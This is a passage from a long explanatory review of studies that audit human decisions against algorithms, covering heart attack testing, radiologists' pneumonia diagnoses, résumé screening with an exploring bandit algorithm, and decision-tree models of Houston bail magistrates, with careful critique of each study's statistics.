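The average cost per life-year looks acceptable because the highest-risk fifth of tests found about 60% of the blockages, but 62% of individual tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year. Even if treatment prevented 30% of the loss, the upper end of the researchers' main range, tests in the three lowest-risk fifths would still exceed that amount. Stress tests were poor value in every risk group.

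Selective labels are not a problem for this half of the audit, since every patient in it had a test.

### The electrocardiogram check

Doctors may also have made the opposite mistake, since the last column of the table shows that they left about 62% of the highest-risk patients untested. If the model's predictions for these untested patients were correct, testing them would have revealed 2,738 blockages in the held-out data, compared with the 266 that doctors' actual tests found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered 2,738 implausible and looked for the reason.

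The main model leaves out the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity, because staff record it after triage and many patients never have one. When the researchers added the ECG for patients who had one, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested.

The original model had learned about blockages mainly from tested patients, and doctors had chosen many of those patients because their ECGs looked worrying. The model did not have the ECGs, so it attributed some of the risk they showed to the facts in the patients' files. A doctor who sent home a patient with the same file but a reassuring ECG was making good use of information the model lacked. An auditor who estimated the missing test results from tested patients with similar files, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with outcomes for jailed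 defendants, would have counted many of these decisions as errors. Adding the ECG to the model does not solve the problem, because a doctor also sees how the patient looks and hears what he says.

### What happened to the untested patients

Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted adverse events in the 30 days after each visit: a heart attack confirmed by a blood test, a cardiac arrest or a death. Widely used clinical rules recommend testing any group in which more than 2% of untested patients have such an event. The researchers claim only that doctors accept this limit and would not knowingly exceed it, not that it is the right one.

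Among all untested patients, the rate was 1.1%, so testing everybody would make no sense. It was 8.3% in the two highest of ten risk bands and 15.6% in the top band. The 15.6% figure is imprecise because the top band holds only 0.15% of untested patients, or roughly 90 visits in the held-out data. The counts are probably too low because, apart from deaths, the records include only patients who came back to the same health system, and a large competing hospital is two blocks away.

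These events show that the patients were at high risk, but their doctors may have known this and judged them too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients whose doctors noted heart damage during the visit. They then looked only at patients who had not had an ECG, which doctors order for anyone they suspect of having a heart problem, however frail. In the highest of four risk bands, 19.1% of patients had neither a test nor an ECG, and 4.3% of these untested patients had an adverse event. Their doctors had probably not recognised the danger.

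One remaining weakness is that the 2% limit includes no extra allowance for people with a high predicted risk of a blockage. They may be sicker in general, and some would have died within a month whatever the doctor did.

### Patients who arrived on high-testing shifts

To find out whether more testing would have helped, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences in testing rates between triage shifts, much as other researchers use differences in leniency between judges. Triage nurses influence whether a doctor orders a test, for instance by mentioning that a patient was sweating. For each patient, the researchers calculated the testing rate among the other patients on the shift, then compared patients who arrived at similar times of the day, week and year. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were nearly identical in age, sex, income and predicted risk.

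Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the share who died within a year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least. That is a reduction of about a third relative to the group's overall death rate of 7.7%. Across all patients, shifts that tested more did not have significantly fewer deaths, so an auditor who looked only at this average would wrongly conclude that the additional tests were wasted.

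The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. On Monday evenings, for example, the highest-risk patients had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the tenth of shifts with the most testing, and a 16.8% chance on the tenth with the least. If that were the full difference between shifts, most of the additional tests would have to save a life to produce an effect this large. Another way of grouping the shifts gives a much wider gap, 32.3% against 5.8%, but the effect would still require one life saved for every ten or eleven additional tests. The assumptions behind the cost estimates imply a rate closer to one in fifty. The margin of error is wide enough to include a much smaller effect.

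A triage team that prompts more tests may also be more alert in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that a generally better team would help other patients too, and they found no such benefit. Their answer is reasonable but not decisive, because the sickest patients have the most to gain from any improvement in care.

The number of patients doctors should have tested but didn't is also uncertain. The additional tests would equal 15.6% of current ones if only the highest-risk fifth of patients benefits and testing rises only to the level of the highest-testing quarter of shifts, or 99.5% if every group for whom testing looks cost-effective benefits. The preferred estimate in Obermeyer's talk *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* is that doctors should keep 38% of current tests and add new ones equal to 16% of the current total, which would cut testing by almost half.

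The researchers repeated part of the audit on 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They again found both errors. Poor-value tests made up 52.6% of all tests done, and the missing tests equalled at least 17.9% of that total. This is evidence that the problem is not limited to one hospital. However, insurance claims contain no ECGs, blood results or arrival times, so the researchers could not repeat their strongest checks on under-testing.

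### Too few facts and too much chest pain

To study why doctors misjudge risk, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of LASSO formulas, each allowed more variables than the last. The formula that best predicted blockages used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted which patients doctors would test used only 49. The extra information in the longer formula helped predict test results but had no detectable relation to doctors' decisions. Doctors gave roughly sensible weights to the facts they used but seemed to neglect many others that each mattered a little.

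The experts' judgments here appear too simple, whereas psychologists such as Dawes had argued that experts do worse than formulas because they make their judgments too complicated. Both could be true, since Dawes compared people with formulas that used a few variables, and modern methods can use hundreds.

Doctors also gave too much weight to some facts, above all chest pain. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer connect this with a model of stereotyping in which a doctor multiplies the true chance of a blockage, given a symptom, by a factor that grows with the ratio

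Pr(symptom | blockage) / Pr(symptom | no blockage)

Chest pain is much more common in people with blockages than in others, so it makes doctors think of heart attacks more than it should. Nausea does not have this effect, and doctors may send a patient whose main complaint is nausea home untested. The evidence supports this pattern for nine typical symptoms taken together. Doctors also gave too little weight to past laboratory results and measurements such as blood pressure.

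The records list only a patient's main complaint, but the doctor also hears what the pain is like and when it began. Some of doctors' apparent overreaction to chest pain could therefore be a response to information missing from the records. However, a risk score built only from symptoms did not help predict test results once the full model's prediction was known, so the extra tests that symptoms prompted did not come back positive unusually often.

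Paying doctors to test less can do harm if they misjudge risk. Doctors on the lowest-testing quarter of shifts tested 0.4% of low-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the highest-testing quarter, but they also tested the highest-risk patients less, by a similar proportion. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest instead giving doctors the predictions to combine with what they can see for themselves.

Trials of other prediction tools give some reason for caution. Medical Xpress' *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (2024) covers a trial in which AI support led to more evidence-based care but did not improve cardiovascular outcomes. ReachMD, a medical news outlet, describes a randomised trial of a score that predicted deaths better than clinicians' intuition did. The score differed from doctors' expectations in about half of cases, yet admissions and lengths of stay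 hardly changed. That trial involved one hospital and was too small to detect most clinical effects.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

The heart attack audit treats doctors mostly as a group. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) compares individual radiologists, without using a predictive model to rank the patients. It uses 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US military. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is available, so different radiologists see similar patients.

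Here too, the outcomes reveal missed cases but not false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a radiologist's patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and returned with one within ten days.

Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, and 100 of each one's patients have pneumonia. The first diagnoses 90 patients and misses 15 cases. The second diagnoses 120 and misses 30. If they ranked patients in the same order and differed only in caution, the second would diagnose everyone the first would, plus 30 more, and could not miss more cases. Since the second did miss more, the second must be less accurate.

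Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. A patient's chance of being diagnosed was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. The chance of having pneumonia missed was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% with one at the 90th.

This finding depends on little more than the assumption that the radiologists had similar patients. To measure how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues also had to assume a model of how radiologists form and act on their impressions. The model implies that the average radiologist considers a missed case 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. By the threshold rule for judges, she should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 6.7), or about 13%. A radiologist who reads X-rays less accurately can rule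 out pneumonia with that much confidence in fewer patients, so it makes sense for her to diagnose it in more of them. In the model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

A hospital that required all its radiologists to diagnose pneumonia at the same rate could make things worse, because the less accurate ones would have to send home patients they were right to worry about. The researchers expect larger gains from improving radiologists' accuracy. Older radiologists and those who read more chest X-rays were more accurate.

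The results are also a reason for caution about the many studies of judges that assume a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient one would. Applied to the radiologists, the same assumption implies, absurdly, that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with it.

### Patients whom the model cannot tell apart

Doctors can make serious mistakes on average and still know things that aren't in the model's data, as the ECG check showed. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) develops a test for such knowledge. No formula can distinguish between patients with identical files, so if a doctor's judgments about them still match who turns out to be ill, she must be using something that isn't in the files.

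Identical files are rare, so the researchers look for groups in which no model from a chosen family can usefully predict the outcome. Let *X* be the file, *Y* the outcome and *α* a small number. A group *S* qualifies if, for every model *f* in the family,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α* within *S*

The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The researchers then calculate it for the doctor's judgment *Ŷ* and the outcome. If the result is clearly different from zero, the doctor adds information that every model in the family lacks. They also prove that, within the group, the best linear formula based only on the doctor's judgment has a lower average squared error than any model in the family, by at least

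4 · Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y*)² − 2*α*

Whether a doctor appears to have private information depends on the family of models she is compared with. A doctor who beats a set of simple models may have information that isn't in the patient's file, or she may be using the file in a way those models can't.

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists who did not see the algorithms' predictions. On average, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 patients (29.6%) as positive. In this group, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients without a collapsed lung, but missed between 7% and 27% of the real cases.

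This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the study took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer for each X-ray, rather than checking what later happened to the patient. Radiologists may share blind spots, as research on knee pain and race suggests, and a shared mistake would then count as the correct answer. The comparison also uses the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, so with a stricter cutoff they might have cleared some of the same patients.

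*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) compares doctors' decisions with outcomes for 3,617 people who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors admitted 86% of them to hospital, although only about 42% needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or had to return after being sent home. A standard points score based on nine facts about the patient did slightly better on average. Admitting everyone who scored more than one point would have put 80% of patients in hospital and caught 98% of the serious cases, whereas the doctors caught 99%.

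When the researchers grouped patients with identical scores on all nine facts, they got 669 groups, most of them too small to analyse. They therefore used a family of decision trees with at most three questions in a row, which left seven groups. Within these groups, doctors' decisions were still associated with outcomes, but adding those decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

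The decision itself may create some of the apparent information. A patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure, while a similar patient at home may recover without one and count as a mild case. The researchers argue that this matters less here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and because their data showed when discharged patients returned.

The researchers then simulated rules that admit everyone in a group, discharge everyone, or leave the choice to the doctor. One rule left only one group to doctors and automated 86% of decisions. Among patients who did not need to stay, it reduced admissions from 77.0% to 53.6%, but it caught only 97.4% of serious cases, below the 99% that clinical guidelines require. A more cautious rule automated only the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients. Doctors had already admitted everyone in that group, so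 the rule would save them time without changing any decisions.

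## Past résumé screening compared with algorithms

Employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job, whereas an untested patient who has a heart attack may return to the hospital. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) audits recruiters despite this missing information. Its data cover 88,666 applications for jobs in business analysis, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company, one of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. The applications were made between January 2016 and April 2019.

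The firm receives about 200 applications for each opening. Its recruiters reject about 95% of applicants based on their online applications alone. They probably work fast, since Lerner and Bergman found in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?* that recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. Applicants who pass this stage have a first interview, and the best of them have further interviews with possible future colleagues, who then vote on whether to make an offer. About 10% of interviewees join the firm.

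Li and colleagues count a recruiter's decision to interview an applicant as a success if the applicant receives an offer and accepts it. Interviews take skilled employees away from their other work, so the firm has a reason to care about the success rate, whatever else it wants from recruits.

### Resemblance and uncertainty

The researchers trained two algorithms on the 2,617 applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then tested them on the 39,947 applications that came later. The inputs were 106 facts about each applicant and job, including education, work history, race and gender. Each month, the algorithms had to select as many people as the recruiters did.

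One algorithm is conventional. It uses LASSO, as the heart attack audit did, to estimate each applicant's chance of joining the firm after an interview, and selects those with the highest estimates. Its AUC is 0.64, at the bottom of the range for courtroom risk tools. It favours people who resemble applicants who succeeded in the past, so if the firm has seldom hired philosophy graduates, they may get low estimates and no interviews, and the firm will never find out whether the estimates were right.

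The other algorithm comes from research on "bandit" problems, named after slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, so it makes sense to spend some plays on machines he has barely tried. Li and colleagues apply this idea by adding an exploration bonus, which is larger for applicants unlike those the firm has already interviewed:

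score = *p* + 1.96 · *B*, where *B* = √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

Here *p* is the estimated chance of success, *x* is the list of facts about the applicant and *x̄* is the average list. *V* is a matrix that records how much these facts have varied among past interviewees, so an unusual fact adds more to the bonus if few past interviewees shared it. The multiplier 1.96 is standard for 95% confidence intervals, so the score is roughly the upper end of that interval, the most optimistic estimate that the data support.

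Suppose, as an invented example, that the file records only whether someone has a philosophy degree, and that 100 of 2,500 past interviewees had one. Then *x̄* is 0.04 and *V* is 2,500 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 96. For a philosophy graduate, *B* is 0.96/√96, or about 0.098. For anyone else, it is 0.04/√96, or about 0.004.

| Applicant | Estimated chance of success | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
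| Anna, philosophy degree | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Ben, no philosophy degree | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

The conventional algorithm would choose Ben, and the exploring one would choose Anna. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the firm interviews another 300 philosophy graduates and their estimated chance stays at 0.20, Anna's score falls to 0.29 and Ben, at 0.32, ranks higher. If many of them succeed, the estimate rises and philosophy graduates no longer need the bonus to be chosen.

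### More hires and a different mix of people

The table gives the main results. The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, because recruiters rejected many of the people the algorithms would have chosen.

| Who selects | Share of selected applicants who join the firm | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

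About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic. Both algorithms also selected more women than the recruiters did.

The exploring algorithm achieved both a higher hiring rate and more diversity than the recruiters, so a trade-off between the two can't justify the recruiters' choices. The conventional algorithm's results alone would have been consistent with such a trade-off. Li and colleagues conclude that recruiters were choosing weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same demographic groups.

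The bonus rewards rarity, not membership of a particular group, but race is one of the algorithm's inputs, and Black and Hispanic applicants are rare in this firm's data. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the Black or Hispanic share of the algorithm's selections fell from 24% to 14%, still higher than in the recruiters' selections, and the hiring rate fell slightly. This version may be more realistic for an American employer, since discrimination law restricts treating applicants differently because of their race.

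The researchers also made the conventional algorithm's selections match the racial mix of the applicant pool, and its estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%. They attribute this to the quota's rigidity, since it applied to each batch of 100 applicants regardless of the candidates' strength. The drop is suspiciously large. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 19% of those selected under the quota. Even if none of them had joined the firm, a 32% rate among the rest would have given an overall rate of 26%. The quota also limited the choice among white and Asian applicants, which may account for some of the difference, but the result is weak evidence that quotas reduce hiring rates this much.

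Exploration should help mainly in the long run, and the 16-month test period was too short to show either algorithm learning much. The researchers therefore simulated a change in which Black applicants became steadily more likely to succeed during 2018. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the conventional one, which selected few Black applicants and so had few outcomes to learn from. When the researchers instead simulated a decline in a minority group's success rate, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer applicants from that group.

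These results apply to one firm that changes its method while others keep theirs. If many firms adopted the same algorithm, they would compete for the same overlooked people, and applicants it scored badly could be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that employers who shared a screening vendor all rejected the same applicant more often than they would have if they had decided independently. The effects on race and gender also depend on the type of algorithm. Many employers now use large language models, and according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favour women and disadvantage Black men when qualifications are identical.

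### Applicants whom nobody interviewed

Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates in the table from the applicants whom recruiters interviewed and an algorithm would also choose. They weighted each one to represent similar applicants whom recruiters turned away. If recruiters interview one in 20 applicants with a certain kind of file, the one they interview counts 20 times. Like the simulation that re-ranked every defendant in New York, this calculation assumes that the human decision-makers have no useful private information.

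The assumption is more plausible here than in court. Recruiters never meet the applicants, and the firm's software reduces each application to standard fields, so they generally don't see a cover letter or even the résumé's layout. They do see some details that the algorithms lack, such as which university someone attended. The algorithms have only the university's region and approximate rank.

The firm assigns applicants to recruiters at random, so the recruiters' choices can be compared. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passes 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters can recognise strong applicants, from the file or from anything else, the applicants passed by strict recruiters should succeed more often, because strict recruiters pass only their favourites. In fact, those applicants did no better than the ones lenient recruiters passed, and if anything did slightly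 worse.

This is evidence against useful private information, but it isn't conclusive. Lenient recruiters might be more skilled, just as radiologists who diagnose pneumonia at different rates differ in accuracy. Their skill could hide the advantage that strictness should bring.

Researchers can also use differences in recruiters' leniency to estimate outcomes for people whom a strict recruiter would reject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict recruiters interview 40 of 1,000 high-scoring applicants and 4 join the firm, while lenient recruiters interview 80 of 1,000 similar applicants and 7 join. The lenient recruiters' 40 extra interviews led to 3 extra hires, so 7.5% of the applicants who get an interview only if their recruiter is lenient join the firm.

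The calculation is valid only if lenient recruiters would pass everyone whom strict recruiters would pass. The same assumption gave absurd results for radiologists. Li and colleagues found that lenient recruiters usually also favoured the applicants whom strict recruiters favoured. They also trained a model on the outcomes of people whom lenient recruiters had passed, and it accurately predicted outcomes for those whom strict recruiters had passed. Both checks make the assumption more plausible.

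The actual estimates show much smaller differences than the main results. Among these borderline applicants, 8.5% of those in the top half of the exploring algorithm's scores would join the firm, compared with 6.3% of those in the bottom half. For the conventional algorithm, the figures are 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences are well within the margin of error. The exploring algorithm's apparent advantage in diversity among these applicants is also too imprecise to be strong evidence, although applicants who scored high on the conventional algorithm were clearly less likely to be Black or Hispanic.

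This is consistent with the estimates of 27% and 32%, because the algorithms would interview only about the top 6% of applicants, who could be much better than the rest of the top half. But it doesn't confirm the estimates, which still depend on the assumption about private information.

Some of the evidence covers only applicants who were interviewed, so it doesn't require guessing how rejected applicants would have fared. During the test period, about 18% of interviewees in the top quarter of the conventional algorithm's scores joined the firm, compared with 10% of all interviewees. The researchers also built a model that imitates the recruiters, like the "predicted judge" in New York. When the conventional algorithm and the imitation each chose the half of interviewees they rated highest, 17% of those chosen only by the algorithm joined the firm, compared with 7% of those chosen only by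 the imitation.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the recruiters. If someone got an interview despite a file that recruiters usually reject, the recruiter may have noticed a strength that the imitation doesn't account for. Such people could make the imitation's low scores look mistaken even when the recruiters were right.

Another problem is that the estimates assume an applicant's chance of success doesn't depend on who else gets an interview. At 200 applications per opening, the test period covered roughly 200 openings, and the recruiters' choices led to about 230 hires. With the same 2,275 interviews, a 32% success rate would mean about 730 hires, far more than the firm seems to have needed. If the estimates are right, a more realistic benefit is that the firm could make the same 230 hires with about 720 interviews.

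### One human decision as the test of another

In this audit, a job applicant's success depends on the interviewers' opinion, so the audit shows how well recruiters predict their colleagues' decisions. That may differ from how well they identify good workers. By contrast, a court records a missed hearing whatever the judge thought of the defendant, and a blood test can confirm a heart attack that the doctor did not expect.

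Suppose graduates of famous and little-known universities would do the job equally well, but interviewers prefer those from famous ones. A recruiter who ignored where candidates studied would send forward many people whom the interviewers then rejected. The audit would count those choices as mistakes, so she would score worse than if she shared the interviewers' prejudice. An algorithm trained on the firm's hires would learn that prejudice.

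Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and present their study as a test of whether algorithms can improve the firm's decisions by the firm's own standards. Exploration doesn't solve it. An exploring algorithm would select more people from a group for interviews, but if interviewers rejected them unfairly, the algorithm would treat the rejections as evidence that the group was weak. Noisy choices by recruiters may not help either. In Cowgill's model, if the firm's grading of interviewees is biased enough, the algorithm cannot reduce that bias, however inconsistent the recruiters are.

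The applicant's decision complicates the measure too, because an excellent candidate who takes a better offer elsewhere counts as a failure. Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) note in *Delegation in Hiring* that outside recruiters have to anticipate whether candidates will accept as well as whether employers will want them. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained new versions of their algorithms to predict offers alone. Both still did better than the recruiters, and the effects on diversity were similar. Black and Hispanic applicants made up less than 2% of the conventional algorithm's choices and about 15% of the exploring one's. Applicants turning down offers therefore doesn't explain the main results, but offers still depend on the interviewers' judgment.

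The firm ultimately cares about how people perform on the job, but it has little data on this. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period have performance ratings, too few to train a good model. The researchers instead checked whether scores based on the original application were related to later performance, using mid-year ratings for 180 employees and promotion records for 233.

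People who scored highly on the model built to imitate the recruiters were less likely to receive the top rating and had no clear advantage in promotions. The algorithms trained to predict hires did a little better. All four correlations between their scores and ratings or promotions were positive, but only the one between the exploring algorithm's score and promotion was statistically clear.

These results are based on roughly 23 top ratings and 19 promotions, both of which are managers' judgments. Everyone in the sample had passed both the recruiters and the interviewers. Someone who looked weak on paper but still got the job had probably impressed the interviewers, so low scores from recruiters could go with good performance even if recruiters ranked the full pool sensibly. The data provide no evidence that recruiters were giving up easy hires to find better workers, which was the most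 obvious defence of their choices, but there are far too few cases to show that the algorithms would have found better workers.

Other researchers have used outcomes that depend less on one firm's opinion. *Better Together* (2025) describes research on managers who overrule job tests. That research measured how long the new workers stayed. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on AI assessment of recorded interviews, followed applicants into the wider job market and found that the AI's assessments predicted their later employment success substantially better than recruiters' did. Getting a job elsewhere still depends on somebody's decision to hire, but the firm testing its recruiters does not make that decision.

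## Models that imitate the judge to reveal inconsistency

The audits described so far all depend on knowing or estimating how cases turned out. Researchers can avoid this by training a model to predict the judge's decision. Courts record every decision, including those to jail people, so selective labels are not a problem. Researchers can use such a model to see which facts are associated with detention and whether two judges treat similar defendants differently, but they can't use it to tell which judge is right, because it includes no data on what the defendants did afterwards.

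The formulas that imitate experts and the "predicted judge" in New York are models of this kind, but their builders also compared them with outcomes. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) use only imitation to ask whether a few simple rules can reproduce a magistrate's bail decisions, and whether different magistrates follow the same rules.

### Bail hearings in Houston

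Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, used to set bail for misdemeanours (less serious crimes) from a price list that started at $500. After a federal lawsuit, the county agreed in 2019 to release most people arrested for misdemeanours without asking for money. A ruling upheld this policy in 2026 (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*).

Some defendants still need a hearing, including those accused of domestic violence and those arrested while already on pretrial release. The magistrate can grant a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave on a promise to return to court, or set a secured bond, which requires payment before release. Some defendants who are refused a personal bond still avoid jail because they can pay the secured one.

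In the study's 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, 21 magistrates refused a personal bond 82.5% of the time. The rate is high partly because the researchers left out cases in which court staff had found the defendant eligible for release and the magistrate agreed without a hearing. The results therefore describe only the harder cases, and magistrates may well agree with each other most often in the easy ones.

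### Many trees that fit equally well

Manchanda and colleagues describe each magistrate with decision trees that ask at most five questions in a row. Instead of keeping only the best tree, they keep every tree *t* that does almost as well as the best one, *t*\*:

*L*(*t*) ≤ 1.01 · *L*(*t*\*)

*L* is the tree's error plus a small penalty for complexity. Statisticians call the result a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that finding every member of such a set is generally impractical but feasible for small decision trees. In Harris County, each magistrate's set contained between 7 and 1,188 trees.

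A single tree can misrepresent what a magistrate cares about. Suppose that nearly everyone arrested while on pretrial release also has an earlier warrant. One tree may use the release and another the warrant, and both will predict equally well. A researcher who saw only the second tree would conclude that the magistrate ignores pretrial release. For one real magistrate, the set includes a tree that uses the defendant's age and another that uses a medical condition instead.

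The full set of trees also makes it harder to dismiss a decision as irregular. If one tree gets a case wrong, another may get it right. The researchers conclude that no good simple rule explains the decision only if every tree gets it wrong.

The researchers fitted further models to repeated random samples of each magistrate's cases and averaged the results to see which facts generally mattered. Age was important for all 21 magistrates and the number of warrants for 19. Whether the defendant was Black ranked among the 15 most important facts for 12 magistrates. This doesn't establish that race influenced them, because a fact can help predict a decision if it is correlated with something missing from the records.

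A fact that predicts a magistrate's decisions may also reveal little about how the magistrate sees risk. Some magistrates tended to grant personal bonds to people whom the immigration authorities wanted to detain. Hearing records suggested that these magistrates expected the authorities to deal with the defendant, so granting a bond did not mean they considered the defendant safe.

### Cases that fit no tree

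About 18% of all cases fit none of the trees in the magistrate's set, with the share ranging from 2% to 33% across magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for 100 of these cases and found an explanation for every one. Some forms contained errors, such as ticks for both a personal and a secured bond. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges or custody outside the county, which the data do not cover.

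The remaining cases involved details that came up at the hearing. For example, two defendants faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. One had made threats and slammed a car door on a woman's ankle. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate granted a personal bond to the first and refused it to the second, but the data record both offences the same way.

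The researchers treat all these cases as noise in the data. However, a detail from the hearing is private information, and a good magistrate may be right to use it. The researchers don't count each type of explanation, so it is unclear how many of the 100 cases reflect bad records and how many reflect attention to the defendant. They could also have read 100 cases that the trees predicted correctly. Those cases would contain unrecorded details too, so finding them in every unexplained case is weaker evidence than it seems.

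### How well the trees describe the magistrates

Manchanda and colleagues removed the unexplained cases and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of decisions, which is the main evidence that magistrates behave like algorithms. The table shows the change for four magistrates.

| Magistrate | Best tree, all cases | New tree, remaining cases |
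|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 84% |
| 2 | 70% | 77% |
| 4 | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 83% | 92% |

Much of this improvement may come from removing the cases that the first trees got wrong. Suppose a magistrate decides by tossing a coin, and her set contains only one tree. The tree matches about half of her decisions by luck. If the researchers remove the other half as unexplained, the tree fits everything that remains, and she appears to follow a rule perfectly. The distortion is smaller when the set contains many different trees, because more of her decisions match at least one of them. But for Magistrate 4, removing 28% of cases, all of which the tree got wrong, would by itself raise the tree's accuracy from 66% to 92%. The new trees could also be slightly more complex, which may explain some of the gain.

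A model that always predicts refusal would be right in 82.5% of all cases. Before the researchers removed any cases, the best tree reached 83% for only eight of the 21 magistrates, even though they scored the trees on the same cases used to fit them. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the trees, because the fitting procedure gave grants and refusals equal total weight. The trees therefore identify more of the grants but misclassify more refusals.

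Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it averages the share of grants and the share of refusals that a model gets right, so always predicting refusal scores only 50%. The new trees score 82% for Magistrate 1 and 93% for Magistrates 4 and 16. Removing the unexplained cases also left the proportions of grants and refusals roughly unchanged. The trees are therefore not simply predicting refusal, but removing difficult cases still raised their scores. The range for all cases, from 61% to 99%, is a better guide to how well simple rules describe these magistrates, although even a score of 99% may only mean that a magistrate refuses almost everyone.

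### Similar cases before different magistrates

To measure consistency, Manchanda and colleagues compared cases in groups of three. Each group contained a case, a similar case decided by the same magistrate, and a similar case decided by a different magistrate. They measured similarity by the distance between the cases' recorded facts, giving more weight to important ones such as offence type and age. They drew about 1,000 groups for each pair of magistrates.

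The same magistrate made the same decision in two similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The 76% figure may be too high, since the researchers also put most magistrates between 60% and 70%, with some near 80%.

They interpret 55% as close to random guessing, but this depends on how often magistrates would agree by chance. If two magistrates refuse shares *p* and *q* of defendants without looking at the files, the probability that they agree is

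*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If both refuse 82.5% of cases, they would agree 71% of the time by chance, so 55% is worse than chance and 76% is only slightly better. The researchers don't say whether they started with equal numbers of grants and refusals. If they did, chance agreement would be 50% and their interpretation would be right.

The same problem affects research on asylum. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) scores each immigration judge by how often other judges made the same decision on applicants of the same nationality, in the same court and five-year period. The score doesn't correct for chance agreement, so where most applications fail, a judge can score highly by refusing nearly everyone.

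In Harris County, the gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either figure alone, because both come from the same groups of cases. But removing the unexplained cases probably widened the gap, because it deletes decisions that depart from a magistrate's own pattern. That makes her look more consistent with herself but doesn't necessarily increase her agreement with her colleagues. Suppose two magistrates decide by coin toss, and each is modeled with a single decision tree. After the removal, each would appear to decide identical files the same way every time, but the two would agree with each other only about half the time.

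Unrecorded facts, such as the severity of an assault, also lead magistrates to decide similar files differently. If these facts were spread evenly among the magistrates, they would tend to lower both figures and could not easily explain the gap. They could help explain it if magistrates saw different kinds of defendants, and Manchanda and colleagues found some sign that they did. A model given only the facts of a case identified the magistrate 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance. Immigration holds, poverty and some offences were unevenly distributed, although age and number of warrants seemed similar across magistrates. Matching cases on recorded facts reduces this problem but cannot remove differences in what the files omit. The New York audits had a stronger basis for comparing judges because they relied on the rota.

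The study's most striking disagreements are the least reliable. It reports that Magistrates 4 and 9 disagree in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or under. This figure compares the predictions of the two magistrates' trees, not their actual decisions, and the trees can exaggerate small differences. Suppose one magistrate grants personal bonds to 20% of younger defendants and 15% of older ones, while another grants them to 15% of younger defendants and 20% of older ones. Because the fitting gives grants and refusals equal total weight, each tree predicts a grant for any group whose grant rate is above that magistrate's average. The first magistrate's tree would predict a grant for every younger defendant and the second's for none. The trees would disagree about all the younger defendants, although the magistrates' actual grant rates for them differ by only five percentage points.

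The magistrates probably do apply different standards, as judges elsewhere do, but the study doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much they differ.

### Features of a face that predict detention

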